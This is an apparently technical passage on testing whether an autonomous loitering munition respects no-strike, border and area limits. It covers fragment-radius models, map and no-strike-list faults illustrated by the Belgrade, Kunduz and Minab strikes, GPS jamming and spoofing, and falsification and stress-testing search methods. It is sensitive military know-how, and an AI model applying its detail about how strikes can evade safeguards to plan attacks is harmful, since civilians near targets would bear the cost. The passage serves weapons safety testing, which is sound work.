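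The threshold is also a policy choice. Under *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), the Defence Staff decides what chance of death or injury civilians may face, with 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. The French keep these values separate from the distances they use to protect their own troops. The same warhead's radius can therefore depend on whether civilians or the firing country's own troops are at risk, and on which country fires it.

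The simplest model of fragments shows how much depends on this choice. If a warhead throws N fragments evenly in all directions, they spread over a sphere, and at distance r there are N/4πr² of them per square metre. A person who presents an area A to the blast then has this chance of being hit at least once:

p(r) = 1 − exp(−NA / 4πr²)

Suppose every hit causes a serious wound, and set NA so that the chance is 10 percent at 150 m:

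| Threshold | Radius, ignoring air resistance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 150 m |
| 1% | 486 m |
| 0.1% | 1,539 m |

Air slows small fragments quickly, so the two larger radii are overestimates, possibly large ones. In the model, the chance barely changes around 150 m, from 10.1 percent at 149 m to 9.9 percent at 151 m, yet only the impact at 149 m breaks the rule.

### Where the circle is wrong

A circle around the impact point doesn't show that a warhead does more harm in some directions than in others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report that in weapon tests, most of the lethal effects, both fragments and debris from the target, went into the half of the circle ahead of the weapon. Planners can therefore recommend a direction of attack that runs parallel to protected objects or away from them, and should leave the crew a window of at least 30 degrees. In the first strike, the clinic is due west of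 the impact. If the munition was flying west, the clinic was directly ahead of it, where the danger is greatest. If it was flying east, the circle probably overstates the danger to the clinic.

The fuze also affects how far a bomb can cause harm. If a bomb buries itself completely before it explodes, the ground absorbs most of its fragments, but the explosion throws out earth and stones, which have their own hazard distance. A burst in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors, because it spreads the fragments more effectively. Switching to an air burst can therefore shrink the radius for a brick ward while enlarging it for people queuing outside. If the clinic is in tents, planners treat everyone in it as outdoors, since canvas doesn't stop fragments.

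A small loitering munition is unlikely to bury itself. If a tester uses a reduced radius for some other weapon, the simulation has to confirm that the weapon was underground when it exploded. The formula can use two radii, say 60 m when the warhead explodes below ground and 150 m when it doesn't. Otherwise, the test would apply the smaller radius even when the fuze goes off early and the warhead explodes on the surface.

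Walls, thick vegetation and occasionally hills can shield people from fragments. Shielding is harder to put in a formula because it depends on what stands between a particular impact and a particular building. The Joint Chiefs warn that common tools for simple line-of-sight checks may not accurately reproduce the effects of the weapon and its fuze. The published radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. If the invented mission takes place on a desert plain, 150 m could be too small.

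The method omits other hazards entirely. It assumes that weapons work as designed, so it leaves out malfunctions and unknown delivery errors. It doesn't count passers-by, such as drivers on a road. It also excludes secondary explosions, because nobody can predict them consistently. If the truck in the first strike is carrying artillery shells, the blast from its cargo might reach much further than the munition's own fragments. The method also has no figures for debris that blast tears from buildings, although troops have seen it injure people in real operations.

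These are reasons for a planner to treat the radius as an estimate. A tester can also simulate the cases that the method excludes. The search program can vary the truck's cargo, jam a control surface late in the dive or put pedestrians on the road. It's best to label the resulting failures by cause. If a hidden load of shells damages the clinic, the munition's software may have worked correctly, but the commander would still want to know that the approved distance was too short.

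There is little public evidence on how well the circles match real strikes. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon calls its process rigorous, says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, and sees no need for operational effectiveness statistics on the software that planners use. Another Defense Daily article includes the argument that recalibrating the process could correct any systematic underestimate of civilian casualties. Without published comparisons, outsiders can't tell whether the radii tend to be too large or too small. Even perfect radii would not prevent target misidentification, which causes most collateral damage incidents, according to operational feedback noted in the 2015 instruction. For example, a munition could comply with every distance rule and still hit a school bus on an empty road because it mistook the bus for an army truck.

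### Danger zones on training ranges

Some fragments fly much further than a weapon's casualty radius. The standard American hand grenade, the M67, has a casualty radius of about 15 m, but its fragments can travel 230 m. Only a few go that far, so the chance that one hits any given person is small.

Military training ranges have to plan for those few fragments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bar the use of their wartime method in live-fire training because it accepts more risk than training allows. Ranges instead surround each firing point and target with a surface danger zone (SDZ) and keep out anyone without permission to be there. Using a zone that extends beyond the installation requires special authorisation. For the Marine Corps, U.S. Army guidance requires a central range office to validate any such case with a program called the Probabilistic SDZ Tool.

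The two kinds of zone serve different needs. Range operators control their land and can wait for another day, so they can use a zone that contains nearly everything. A commander in a war who applied the same standard would have few places left to strike. With the 10 m total error above and bell-curve errors, a 10 m radius around the aim point contains 90 percent of impacts. Range operators who wanted to contain all but one in 10,000 would need a 20 m radius, before allowing for fragments.

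Testers can use the range figure as an upper limit. Suppose fragments from the invented munition can fly up to 600 m. The strike at (9,950, 1,000), which passed the border rule by 300 m, could then put a fragment 150 m inside the neighbouring country.

### Directional shapes

A shape that turns with the weapon's direction of flight can improve on the circle. Suppose the effects of the invented munition reach 150 m ahead of the impact but only 60 m behind it. If the munition was flying east when it hit (7,180, 3,000), the clinic was 130 m behind the impact and the strike passes the test by 70 m. If it was flying west, the clinic was 130 m ahead and the strike fails by 20 m, as before.

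The tester can still enlarge the clinic into a forbidden zone and test a point against it, but the zone must be a mirror image of the munition's effects. A munition flying east throws its fragments furthest to the east, so it endangers the clinic from a greater distance when it detonates to the west. The forbidden zone therefore extends 150 m from the clinic's west wall and 60 m from its east wall. A program that doesn't flip the shape will put the larger margin on the wrong side. The program must also compute a new zone for each direction of attack or use a set prepared in advance, and the trace must record the munition's heading at detonation.

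In a nearly vertical dive, a circle may be more accurate than the directional shape, because "ahead" is mostly down and a warhead that throws its fragments sideways will scatter them all around. A sharp line between front and back also causes trouble for the search, because the score can jump when the heading changes by one degree. A smooth, egg-like outline avoids this.

### Bounding a probability

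Probability contours replace the single edge with several lines, each marking a different chance of a wound. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a crude version to estimate casualties indoors. For guided weapons, planners count everyone in the affected part of a building as a casualty if that part lies in the inner half of the radius, and a quarter of them if it lies only in the outer half. A tester with a fragment model can calculate the chance of a wound at any distance. By the simple formula above, a person at the clinic's east wall has a 13 percent chance of being wounded in the first strike.

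A rule can then limit the chance of harm over many simulated detonations. The case for this is clearest when a strike is close to the distance limit. If the munition aims at a parked truck exactly 160 m east of the clinic, the strike only just satisfies the release rule. The munition would have to land more than 10 m west of the truck to come within 150 m of the clinic. One impact in ten misses by more than 10 m, but most of those miss in other directions or not far enough west, so only about 1.6 percent of impacts are too close to the clinic.

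About 16 in 1,000 simulated dives therefore break the detonation rule, even though the decision to attack met the standard. A search program that can choose the delivery error will find such a dive almost immediately. Moving the truck 10 m further from the clinic cuts the chance of a violation to roughly 1 in 100,000, but no distance cuts it to zero, because the bell curve of delivery errors has no end. Under a strict rule, a search that can choose errors of any size can find a failure for every strike on the map.

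The tester can limit the errors that the search may use, or can replace the strict rule with one such as:

in at most 1 percent of simulated detonations, d_k(impact point) < R

This rule applies to a large set of traces, so testing it takes more work than checking a formula against one flight. If 300 random dives produce no impact within 150 m of the clinic, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true chance of such an impact is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 dives without a failure. The tester must also know how often each error occurs, whereas a search for violations needs only the range of possible errors. A bell curve probably understates the chance of a large miss, because the worst misses tend to come from broken fins and faulty sensors rather than from ordinary scatter.

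The rule can also average the chance of a wound at the clinic over all the dives, which removes the sudden change at 150 m. But the average can be low even when the chance is high in some conditions. If the chance is close to zero in still air and 8 percent in a strong crosswind, and such winds occur one day in ten, the average is 0.8 percent, which the rule allows. The search should therefore choose the wind and the target's position, and the simulator should average only over the remaining random scatter.

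### When effects alone are a failure

Which radius to use depends on the limit. Outside its two exceptions, a no-fire area forbids even one fragment, so the rule should use the furthest distance that a fragment can fly:

always (detonation implies (d_k(impact point) ≥ 600 m or an exception applies))

If the clinic were a no-fire area, the first strike would score −470 m. Before enlarging a no-fire area, the tester should check whether the staff already included a margin for fragments, because adding a second one would rule out lawful strikes.

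The instruction describes sites on the no-strike list as protected from the "effects of military operations", which on its own would suggest an equally strict rule. But an officer may approve the effects of a nearby strike, though not an attack on the site itself. The tester therefore needs one rule with no radius for the attack itself and another for the effects:

always (detonation implies d_k(impact point) ≥ 0)

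always (detonation implies (d_k(impact point) ≥ 150 m or an officer had approved the effects))

The first strike passes the first rule by 130 m but fails the second by 20 m, unless someone had approved a strike that close. Since the truck was 330 m from the clinic when the munition committed, quite possibly nobody thought approval was necessary. The munition should have predicted the impact and broken off its dive.

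Borders work differently again. Under the 2015 instruction, a border with no fence, wall or other structure isn't a no-strike site. If planners cannot keep a weapon's effects from crossing it, however, the target becomes a "Sensitive Target" and needs approval at a higher level. With b as the signed distance from the border, the rule at release is:

always (release implies (b(aim point) ≥ 160 m or a higher authority had approved the strike))

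A munition that aims at (9,950, 1,000) passes with 290 m to spare. If it aimed at a truck 100 m short of the border, it would need the approval, even though neither the munition nor its impact would leave home territory. That approval authorises the strike only within the American chain of command. The neighbouring government has not consented, so a commander who wants no fragments to cross the border should order a no-fire area along it, and the 600 m radius then applies.

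Limits between friendly units resemble the border rule, except that the neighbouring unit gives the approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's fire support doctrine includes a restrictive fire line, which a commander draws between two friendly forces moving towards each other. Neither force may fire across it, or let effects cross it, without coordinating with the other. Across ordinary unit boundaries, even smoke and illumination normally require coordination when they affect the neighbouring unit. Smoke drifts with the wind and can travel much further than fragments, so it needs its own model.

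The remaining limit is the authorised area. The second strike landed 50 m inside it, but its effects reached 100 m past the edge. The American directive requires systems to complete engagements within a geographic area but doesn't cover where fragments land. Unless the order states otherwise, the tester should apply the limit to the impact point and leave the protection of whatever lies beyond the edge to the rules for sites, borders and neighbouring units. If the commander also wants the effects contained, the order has to include a radius and the chance of harm it represents.

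## Wrong maps, old lists and uncertain positions

The margins around the clinic are useful only if the map shows the clinic's true location and the navigation system gives the munition's true position. If either is wrong, the munition can stay within every limit in its memory and still hit the clinic. The tester therefore has to choose which map and which position the formula uses.

### Four ways to score one release

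In the simulator, the munition's position, as estimated from satellite signals and motion sensors, can differ from its true position. The map loaded before launch can also differ from the true map, on which the tester places every building.

In each row below, the munition commits to a truck parked at the centre of the clinic, 50 m inside the walls, and only the cause differs. The scores, in metres, are for the no-strike rule at release, so "position" means the position of the aim point.

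| Cause | True position, true map | True position, loaded map | Believed position, true map | Believed position, loaded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is missing from the file | −50 | +∞ | −50 | +∞ |
| The file puts the clinic 130 m too far east | −50 | +80 | −50 | +80 |
| Navigation puts the truck 130 m too far east | −50 | −50 | +80 | +80 |
| The software ignores the list | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

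The tester should decide whether a flight passed by scoring the true position against the true map, because only that comparison gives the right verdict every time. It doesn't show the cause of a failure, so the other three comparisons are used for that. Scoring the true position against the loaded map reveals navigation errors but misses map errors, while scoring the believed position against the true map reveals map errors but misses navigation errors. Scoring the believed position against the loaded map uses only information the munition had, so a negative score there means that the decision software violated its own rule.

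Two errors can cancel each other. If the file and the navigation are both 130 m too far east, an attack on the same truck scores +80 m in both mixed comparisons. But the munition's own data would place the truck inside the clinic, and working software would block the attack. The mixed comparisons are therefore reliable only when there is a single error.

After a real mission, investigators have to work out the true position from radar, video or the crater, and the correct map from a survey of the ground.

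### Why the weapon's own file can't reveal a missing hospital

Suppose a tester scores strikes with the munition's own no-strike file. If L is the set of sites in that file, the score is:

the smallest d_k(aim point) over every site k in L and every release

If the hospital isn't in L, its position isn't used in this calculation. The tester could move the hospital anywhere on the map, even directly under the aim point, and the score would stay the same. Running more simulations, adding stronger winds or using a better search program won't reveal a strike on the hospital. Any failure the program reports will concern some other site.

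In a simulation, the tester invents the true map. For a real town, the tester needs a second map made from sources not used for the first. A database query can then find each hospital on the second map that lacks a nearby no-strike entry, without a simulated flight. Simulating an attack on each of those hospitals can then show whether anything else would have stopped it.

### How the American list is built

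US forces keep their no-strike entries in a national intelligence database, and each regional command is responsible for the list in its area. Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff can start a list by searching the database for a core set of category codes, such as those for medical facilities, civilian schools and dams. They then add sites that allies, other government departments and military units report, sometimes by phone or fax.

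The search relies on category codes, so it misses a clinic that someone has coded as a barracks. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supervises the entries, has to check for wrong codes, inaccurate city-centre coordinates, numbers attached to the wrong name, and sites with several numbers or names. Duplicates are a problem because an analyst may correct one record but not the other.

Protected sites need the same accuracy as targets, and analysts should record each site's centre and corner points. A school or clinic on a military base needs its own outline and its own record, and staff must assume it is in protected use unless someone confirms otherwise. But the finished list need only contain a single coordinate for each site, with a note of how it was derived. A program that treats that point as the whole site can never detect a direct hit, since the distance to a point is never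 negative. Adding the 150 m effects radius makes the rule work again, but the margin is then 50 m too small at the middle of each clinic wall and 71 m too small at the corners.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff rank the sources of coordinates by accuracy:

1. a database of stereo images made for measuring positions
2. positions computed from several images together
3. precise single images corrected for terrain
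4. a standard set of base images, in 1 m, 5 m and 10 m versions
5. satellite images without such controls

Coordinates from the 5 m and 10 m base images or from the fifth source are too inaccurate for the software that draws collateral damage circles.

Images that planners use for a collateral damage estimate should be at most 90 days old, or 180 if the joint force commander grants a waiver because intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. A footnote states that this limit does not imply any standard for refreshing the database, so a planner could comply while using a month-old image with a ten-year-old database label.

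Small towns probably fare worst, because analysts who have no target list or search area start with the national capital and then work through the other cities from largest to smallest.

Before any attack, staff must check the target against the latest no-strike list. If that list is correct, the check catches errors caused by using an old copy, but it does not catch a site that was never listed. Commands can at least list an unverified site to protect it while analysts confirm what it is and where it is.

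### Belgrade and Kunduz

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July that an officer had estimated the office's position from its street address, using a method far too crude for aiming bombs. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China rejected this explanation.

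The no-strike rule at release would have flagged the strike if scored on the true map, but passed it on the stored map. A simulation would have needed two map faults at once to reproduce this strike, so a search that tries one at a time would never find it. With only the office in the wrong place, the aim point would have fallen on an embassy that the databases protected, and with only the embassy in the wrong place, the bombs would have hit the office.

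The US no-strike list correctly included the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, when an American gunship attacked it on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières had given US forces the hospital's coordinates. US Central Command's investigation, published the following April, found that the aircraft had taken off early without the list and that an electronic failure in flight then cut off its data messages. The crew had coordinates for a building held by Taliban fighters, but the aircraft had moved further away to avoid a missile threat, and its sensors pointed at an open field when the crew entered them. The crew then chose the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital.

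About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates of that building to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. The no-strike rule at release would have flagged the attack if someone had run it at the headquarters, but aboard the aircraft, where no sites were loaded, it would have passed any target in the city. A simulation would have reproduced the failure only if the tester had included an empty no-strike file, a failed data link and a misdirected sensor on the same flight.

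People chose the targets in both cases, but an autonomous weapon would depend on the same kind of list and might have no radio contact with a person.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American-led war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. A letter from members of the House of Representatives, which the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) published on 8 October, cites reports of 175 civilian deaths, including 120 children.

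Evidence from the site suggests that a navigation fault was not the cause. Human Rights Watch (2026) judged that highly accurate guided munitions had hit the site, rather than weapons that had gone astray. The weapons apparently hit the location they were sent to, so the remaining question is what the planners' data showed there.

By 2026 it should have shown a school. Satellite images that The Washington Post (2026) examined with experts show that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. More walls built in 2022 separated what is now a clinic from the surrounding buildings. The school also had a local business listing and dozens of photographs of its pupils online, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

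The American data was apparently out of date. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary in July that, according to US officials, DIA information showed the school building as part of the base. He also cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned this as early as 2019, yet the building kept passing revalidation as a target. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen from the same month, cites unnamed sources who said that senior commanders, in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war, bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date.

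None of this is an official finding yet. The first stages of the military's review indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen reports, and an investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. In October the House members were still complaining that the Pentagon had neither released the findings nor publicly accepted responsibility. Outdated data is a probable cause, and several accounts agree on it, but outsiders can't yet trace how it led to the order to strike. It is also unclear whether planners made a damage estimate and, if they did, how old the images they used were.

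This strike violates the no-strike rule at both release and detonation when checked against the true map, but passes both checks on a map that shows the school as part of the base. A search that varied wind, jamming and navigation error would not have produced this failure, because the flight itself probably went as planned. The simulation would have had to include a map with a missing inner boundary, so that the school and barracks were stored as one outline. Revalidation doesn't correct such a fault if each new check uses the same record.

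A later strike in the same war may have failed in the opposite way. On 1 September an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak killed five people. According to press reports cited in the letter from the Office of Rep. Crow, US Navy aircraft had launched six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one missed. The Pentagon has not acknowledged responsibility. If the reports are right, the map may have been accurate, and the strike could pass the no-strike rule when the weapons were released and fail it only when one detonated.

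### Missiles and drones over the wrong border

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, 124 km inside the country by Pakistan's account. Nobody died. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Its court of inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

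The rule "never fly across the border" would have flagged the flight with either map, because both placed the border correctly. The time rule would have flagged it sooner. No one had authorised a launch, so there was no engagement window and any release was a violation. But a simulation of this missile would almost certainly have begun with an ordered launch, and varying the wind or navigation error would not have reproduced the maintenance accident. To include the fault, the tester has to start the simulation on the ground, with the missile connected and technicians working on it.

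Drones that stray over borders are closer to the invented mission. In August 2025 a drone crashed in southern Estonia. Estonian officials thought that Ukraine had probably launched it at Russia and that Russian electronic interference had pushed it off course. Ukrainian drones came down in Finland and the Baltic states in March 2026, and Ukraine blamed Russian interference.

The cause is more disputed for the roughly 20 Russian drones that entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Belarus, which some of them had crossed, said jamming had sent them off course, whereas the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. The border formula gives the same negative score in either case because a trace of true positions doesn't record intent.

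Interference takes two forms, which need different simulations. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the drone has to navigate by its motion sensors, and their errors build up. If the munition's velocity estimate is wrong by 1 m/s towards the east, a munition that starts 520 m from the border can drift across it in less than nine minutes. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one. Suppose a spoofer makes the munition place itself 1,000 m west of where it is. The munition tries to patrol at 9,500 m east, and so flies at 10,500 m:

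| Position used | Signed distance from the border |
|---|---|
| Believed | +900 m |
| True | −100 m |

A test based on the munition's own log would pass this flight. A simulation would have included the fault only if the search could shift the navigation signal by a kilometre. Many testers would instead add a few metres of random noise and never see a boundary crossing.

### When a position is only probable

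Even without interference, position estimates are uncertain, so a munition near the edge of a zone could be on either side. *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Tiger and Heintz, 2020) gives the example of a drone whose best estimate puts it outside a no-fly zone. The chance that the drone is actually inside is 10 percent at one level of uncertainty and 40 percent at a higher level, though the estimate is the same. Ordinary robustness is computed from the estimate alone, so it has the same positive value in both cases.

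If the zone has a long straight edge and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of being inside is:

P(inside) = Φ(−d/σ)

Here d is the estimated distance outside the edge, σ is the standard deviation of the position error in each direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the invented mission, suppose the munition's estimate puts it 25 m outside a zone. The closed airfield is large enough for the formula to apply. The helicopter pad is only 100 m wide, so its column also allows for the far side and the two ends:

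| σ | Chance of being over the airfield | Chance of being over the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11% | 10% |
| 100 m | 40% | 11% |
| 300 m | 47% | 2% |

A tester can now write a rule about the probability itself:

for each zone k: always (P(inside zone k) ≤ 5%)

This requires an estimated distance of at least 33 m from a straight edge when σ is 20 m, and 164 m when σ is 100 m. A fixed safety margin of 50 m would be needlessly wide in the first case and much too narrow in the second. Tiger and Heintz criticize fixed error margins in general for ignoring the uncertainty that the navigation system has already computed.

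The bottom row of the table, however, shows a flaw in the 5 percent rule. A munition with a σ of 300 m is nearly lost, but it passes the rule at the pad because its possible positions cover an area far larger than the pad. The rule needs a separate limit on σ, or a munition could pass because its position is so uncertain.

The 5 percent limit also applies to each moment separately. If the munition passes ten zones and has an independent 5 percent risk of entering each, the chance that it enters at least one is 40 percent.

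Tiger and Heintz designed their language for checks during a flight. The standard STL algorithm works backwards through a finished trace, so it can't detect a violation while the munition could still turn away. Their method, called progression, rewrites the formula each time a sample arrives. "Stay outside for the next 10 s" becomes "stay outside for the next 9 s" after one second outside the zone, and becomes false as soon as a sample falls inside it. The rewritten formula can in principle grow exponentially, though earlier work found that this isn't a problem in typical uses. Rules can also cover predicted positions, so a tester could set a limit on the predicted probability that the munition will be inside a zone ten seconds from now.

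These probabilities are only as accurate as the munition's estimate of its own error. If a spoofed receiver reports a σ of 5 m and a position 500 m outside the zone, the calculated risk is practically zero wherever the munition really is. The calculation also omits any hospital missing from the munition's stored zones, because the munition computes probabilities only for those zones.

The simulator has the munition's true position, so the tester can judge a simulated flight without probabilities. Testing the munition's risk estimates is more useful. Across many flights, the tester collects all the moments when the munition estimated about a 10 percent risk of being inside the zone and counts how often it was inside. If it was inside 30 percent of the time, the navigation system is overconfident, and the 5 percent rule gives less protection than it appears to.

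### Adding map faults to the search

A search program can vary the loaded map just as it varies the wind. Most of the faults below have a precedent in the American instruction or in one of the incidents:

| Fault in the loaded map | What the search chooses |
|---|---|
| Missing entries | Which sites, up to two at a time |
| Outdated file | The date of the version loaded |
| Shifted outline | Distance and direction |
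| Merged outlines | Which inner boundary disappears |
| Misplaced target | Distance and direction |
| Late update | The delay of each message |

The faults must affect only the munition's copy of the file. If the formula used the same copy, deleting a site would remove a term from the minimum, so the score would rise or stay the same. A program searching for low scores would then learn not to change the file.

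With 200 sites on the list, there are 200 ways to delete one and 19,900 ways to delete two. Most of these deletions don't matter because the munition never goes near the sites, so the tester can choose only from sites close to where targets may appear. Loading an old version of the whole file is often more realistic than deleting entries at random, because it removes together everything that analysts have added since that version.

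A search that is allowed to delete the clinic from the no-strike list and park a truck inside it will find a violation immediately. That result is correct but not very informative, because any munition that relies on the list would commit the same violation. The search becomes informative if the mission has a second safeguard, such as software that recognises a red cross on a roof or a headquarters that checks coordinates before release, because the tester can then look for flights in which both safeguards fail.

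The useful result from a test with shifted outlines is the smallest shift that causes a violation. Suppose the munition aims only at points at least 160 m from the clinic's recorded outline, and always hits its aim point. The outline has to be off by more than 10 m before a warhead can land within 150 m of the real clinic, and by more than 160 m before one can hit the building. Better imagery can prevent errors of about 10 m. An error of 160 m suggests a blunder, such as a wrong datum or an old address, which an independent check can catch.

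The effect of a late update also depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a field hospital opens in tents at 1,100 s, headquarters sends the new entry at once, and the munition commits to a vehicle beside the tents at 1,200 s. If the message takes less than 100 s to arrive, it prevents the attack. If it takes up to 118 s, the munition can still break off its dive. After that, the strike is unavoidable. If headquarters learns of the hospital only at 1,250 s, even instant transmission would be too late. The trace should therefore record when a site opened, when it entered the official list and when the munition received the new entry.

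When a flight with several disturbances fails, the tester can rerun it with the same wind, navigation errors and target movements but a correct file. If the violation disappears, the file error was necessary to cause it. If the munition still hits the clinic, correcting the file alone would not have prevented the strike.

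## How a search finds a boundary violation

Suppose the munition dives on a truck parked 100 m inside the eastern edge of the authorised area, far from the clinic and the other edges. Two disturbances can push the impact east. A navigation bias b, which is a constant error in the munition's estimate of its own position, moves the impact by b metres. A wind w from the west moves it 4 m for every metre per second. The tester lets b vary from 0 to 60 m and w from 0 to 15 m/s, so the out-of-bounds rule at detonation gives this score:

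margin = 100 − b − 4w

The search program doesn't have this formula, so it can only choose values for b and w, run a simulation and compute the margin from the trace.

A search can find a violation only if the disturbance ranges are wide enough to allow one. With both disturbances at their maximum, the impact moves 120 m and lands 20 m outside the area. If the tester had capped the bias at 40 m, the impact could move at most 100 m, just reaching the boundary, and no search, however long, could find a violation. The tester should therefore base the limits on receiver tests and weather records, and publish those limits with the result.

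### Four simulations or eighteen

A simple search might go like this:

| Run | Bias b | Wind w | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 5 m/s | +70 m |
| 2 | 50 m | 5 m/s | +30 m |
| 3 | 10 m | 12 m/s | +42 m |
| 4 | 60 m | 15 m/s | −20 m |

Only the bias changed between runs 1 and 2, and adding 40 m of bias reduced the margin by 40 m. Only the wind changed between runs 1 and 3, and adding 7 m/s of wind reduced the margin by 28 m, or 4 m for each metre per second. If those trends continue, the margin is lowest when both disturbances are at their maximum. The program tries that combination, gets a negative margin and stops.

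Random testing takes longer. On a chart of bias against wind, the violations fill a triangle in one corner, with sides of 20 m and 5 m/s. Its area is ½ × 20 × 5 = 50 units, out of 60 × 15 = 900 for the whole chart, so a random run has a 1 in 18 chance of finding a violation, and the first violation takes 18 runs on average. A tester who stops after 18 runs has a 36 percent chance of having found nothing. A 95 percent chance of finding a violation requires 53 runs.

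The margin helps more when violations are rarer. If the truck were parked 115 m inside the edge, the triangle would shrink to about 3 units and random testing would need 288 runs on average, while the guided search would still need four.

### When the margin is a poor guide

Four runs are enough here because the margin falls at a steady rate. In a realistic simulator, the munition's guidance might fully correct for light winds but run out of control authority in strong ones, so the first few runs would give the wrong trend. Search programs therefore keep revising their predictions.

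One common method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the margin for every untried combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then picks the combination with the largest expected improvement on the lowest margin yet found. That combination may have a low predicted margin, or a prediction so uncertain that the true margin could be low.

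In *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set*, Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues change what the program measures. They compute a description of every possible trace that would break the rule, divide it into boxes, and run a separate search towards each box. In the invented mission, one search might aim for an impact past the eastern edge and another for an impact past the southern edge. They report speedups of 10 to 100 times over existing methods. The description takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the rule, so a tester can reuse it for every weapon that has to obey that rule. Their experiments covered only signals with a single measured quantity, while a position on a map needs two.

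Sometimes a search that follows the margin gets stuck where every small change makes the score worse, even though a violation exists elsewhere. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* measured how often this happened with a rule about engine speed in a car model. A widely used optimiser started from 50 random points, with 2,500 simulations for each attempt, and only 12 attempts found a violation. When the rule was combined with a second requirement, no attempt found one, even though the same inputs still broke the rule. A tester whose search fails should restart it from other points and also try purely random runs, which don't use the score.

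### Stopping and replaying

*A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to testing self-driving cars, uses S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool for MATLAB. The user has to supply only a formula, ranges for the parameters and code that starts a simulation. A setting in the guide's example makes the tool stop at the first violation. This saves time if an engineer is going to fix the fault and search again, but the search has to continue if the commander wants to know every way the munition can leave its area.

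The tester then replays the flight with the same inputs and random numbers, which should produce the same −20 m margin. If it doesn't, something outside the tester's control is affecting the simulation, such as how quickly the computer processes messages, and the tester needs several replays to see how often the violation occurs. A replay with a shorter time step shows whether the simulation misplaced the impact point because the original step was too long.

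Rerunning the flight with only the bias or only the wind gives a margin of +40 m in each case, so this violation needs both. The tester can also reduce the disturbances until the violation disappears. If a bias of 52 m and a wind of 12.5 m/s still put the warhead 2 m outside the boundary, that flight is more useful to an engineer than one with every disturbance at its limit.

### The most likely violation

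Plain falsification treats every combination within the ranges as equally acceptable. The search above ended at the extreme corner, which might be a combination no munition will ever meet. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely violation. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system.

To use it, the tester must specify how likely each disturbance is. Suppose b and w are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 20 m and 5 m/s. Negative values now mean a bias to the west or a wind from the east. The likelihood of a combination falls as this sum grows:

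(b/20)² + (w/5)²

The most likely violation is the combination with the smallest sum of squares that moves the impact at least 100 m. One standard deviation of either disturbance moves the impact by 20 m, so it takes five in total to reach the edge. Splitting them equally gives 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, while a split of 2 and 3 gives 13 and a split of 0 and 5 gives 25. The equal split has the smallest sum and corresponds to b = 50 m and w = 12.5 m/s. That point is exactly on the edge, so the violation lies just beyond it. The corner that the plain search found, at three standard deviations each, is about 16 times less likely.

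The chance of any violation at all is about 2 in 10,000. The total push, b + 4w, has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²) = 28.3 m, so 100 m is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. The random search found a violation in 18 runs on average only because it tried extreme values as often as ordinary ones. With disturbances drawn from the bell curves, the first violation would take about 4,900 runs on average.

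A search inside the original ranges can show that violations exist, but the ranges are too narrow for estimating how often violations occur. Their limits, a bias of 60 m and a wind of 15 m/s, are each three standard deviations from the mean. Under the bell curves, almost two-thirds of the chance of a violation still comes from flights in which at least one disturbance exceeds its range, such as a bias of 70 m with a wind of only 8 m/s.

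### How adaptive stress testing works

Real disturbances change during a flight, so the program has to choose a whole sequence of them. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem this way:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

At each step, s is the state of the simulation and a is the disturbance the program chooses. E is the set of states that count as failures. In the invented mission, E would contain every state in which the warhead detonates outside the area.

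*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the search as a loop. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The program computes a reward from these results, and over many simulated flights it learns which sequences of disturbances produce the highest reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The method doesn't require knowing how the munition's software works.

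Suppose the dive has five independent, normally distributed gusts, each lasting 5 s, and the impact point moves in proportion to their sum. One gust of five standard deviations then pushes the warhead as far as five gusts of one standard deviation each. The sum of squares is 25 for the single gust and 5 for the five smaller ones, which makes the smaller gusts about 22,000 times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would therefore tend to produce a moderate wind that blows throughout the dive, which a meteorologist would find more believable than one enormous gust. Real gusts are correlated with their neighbours, and the tester's model should include that.

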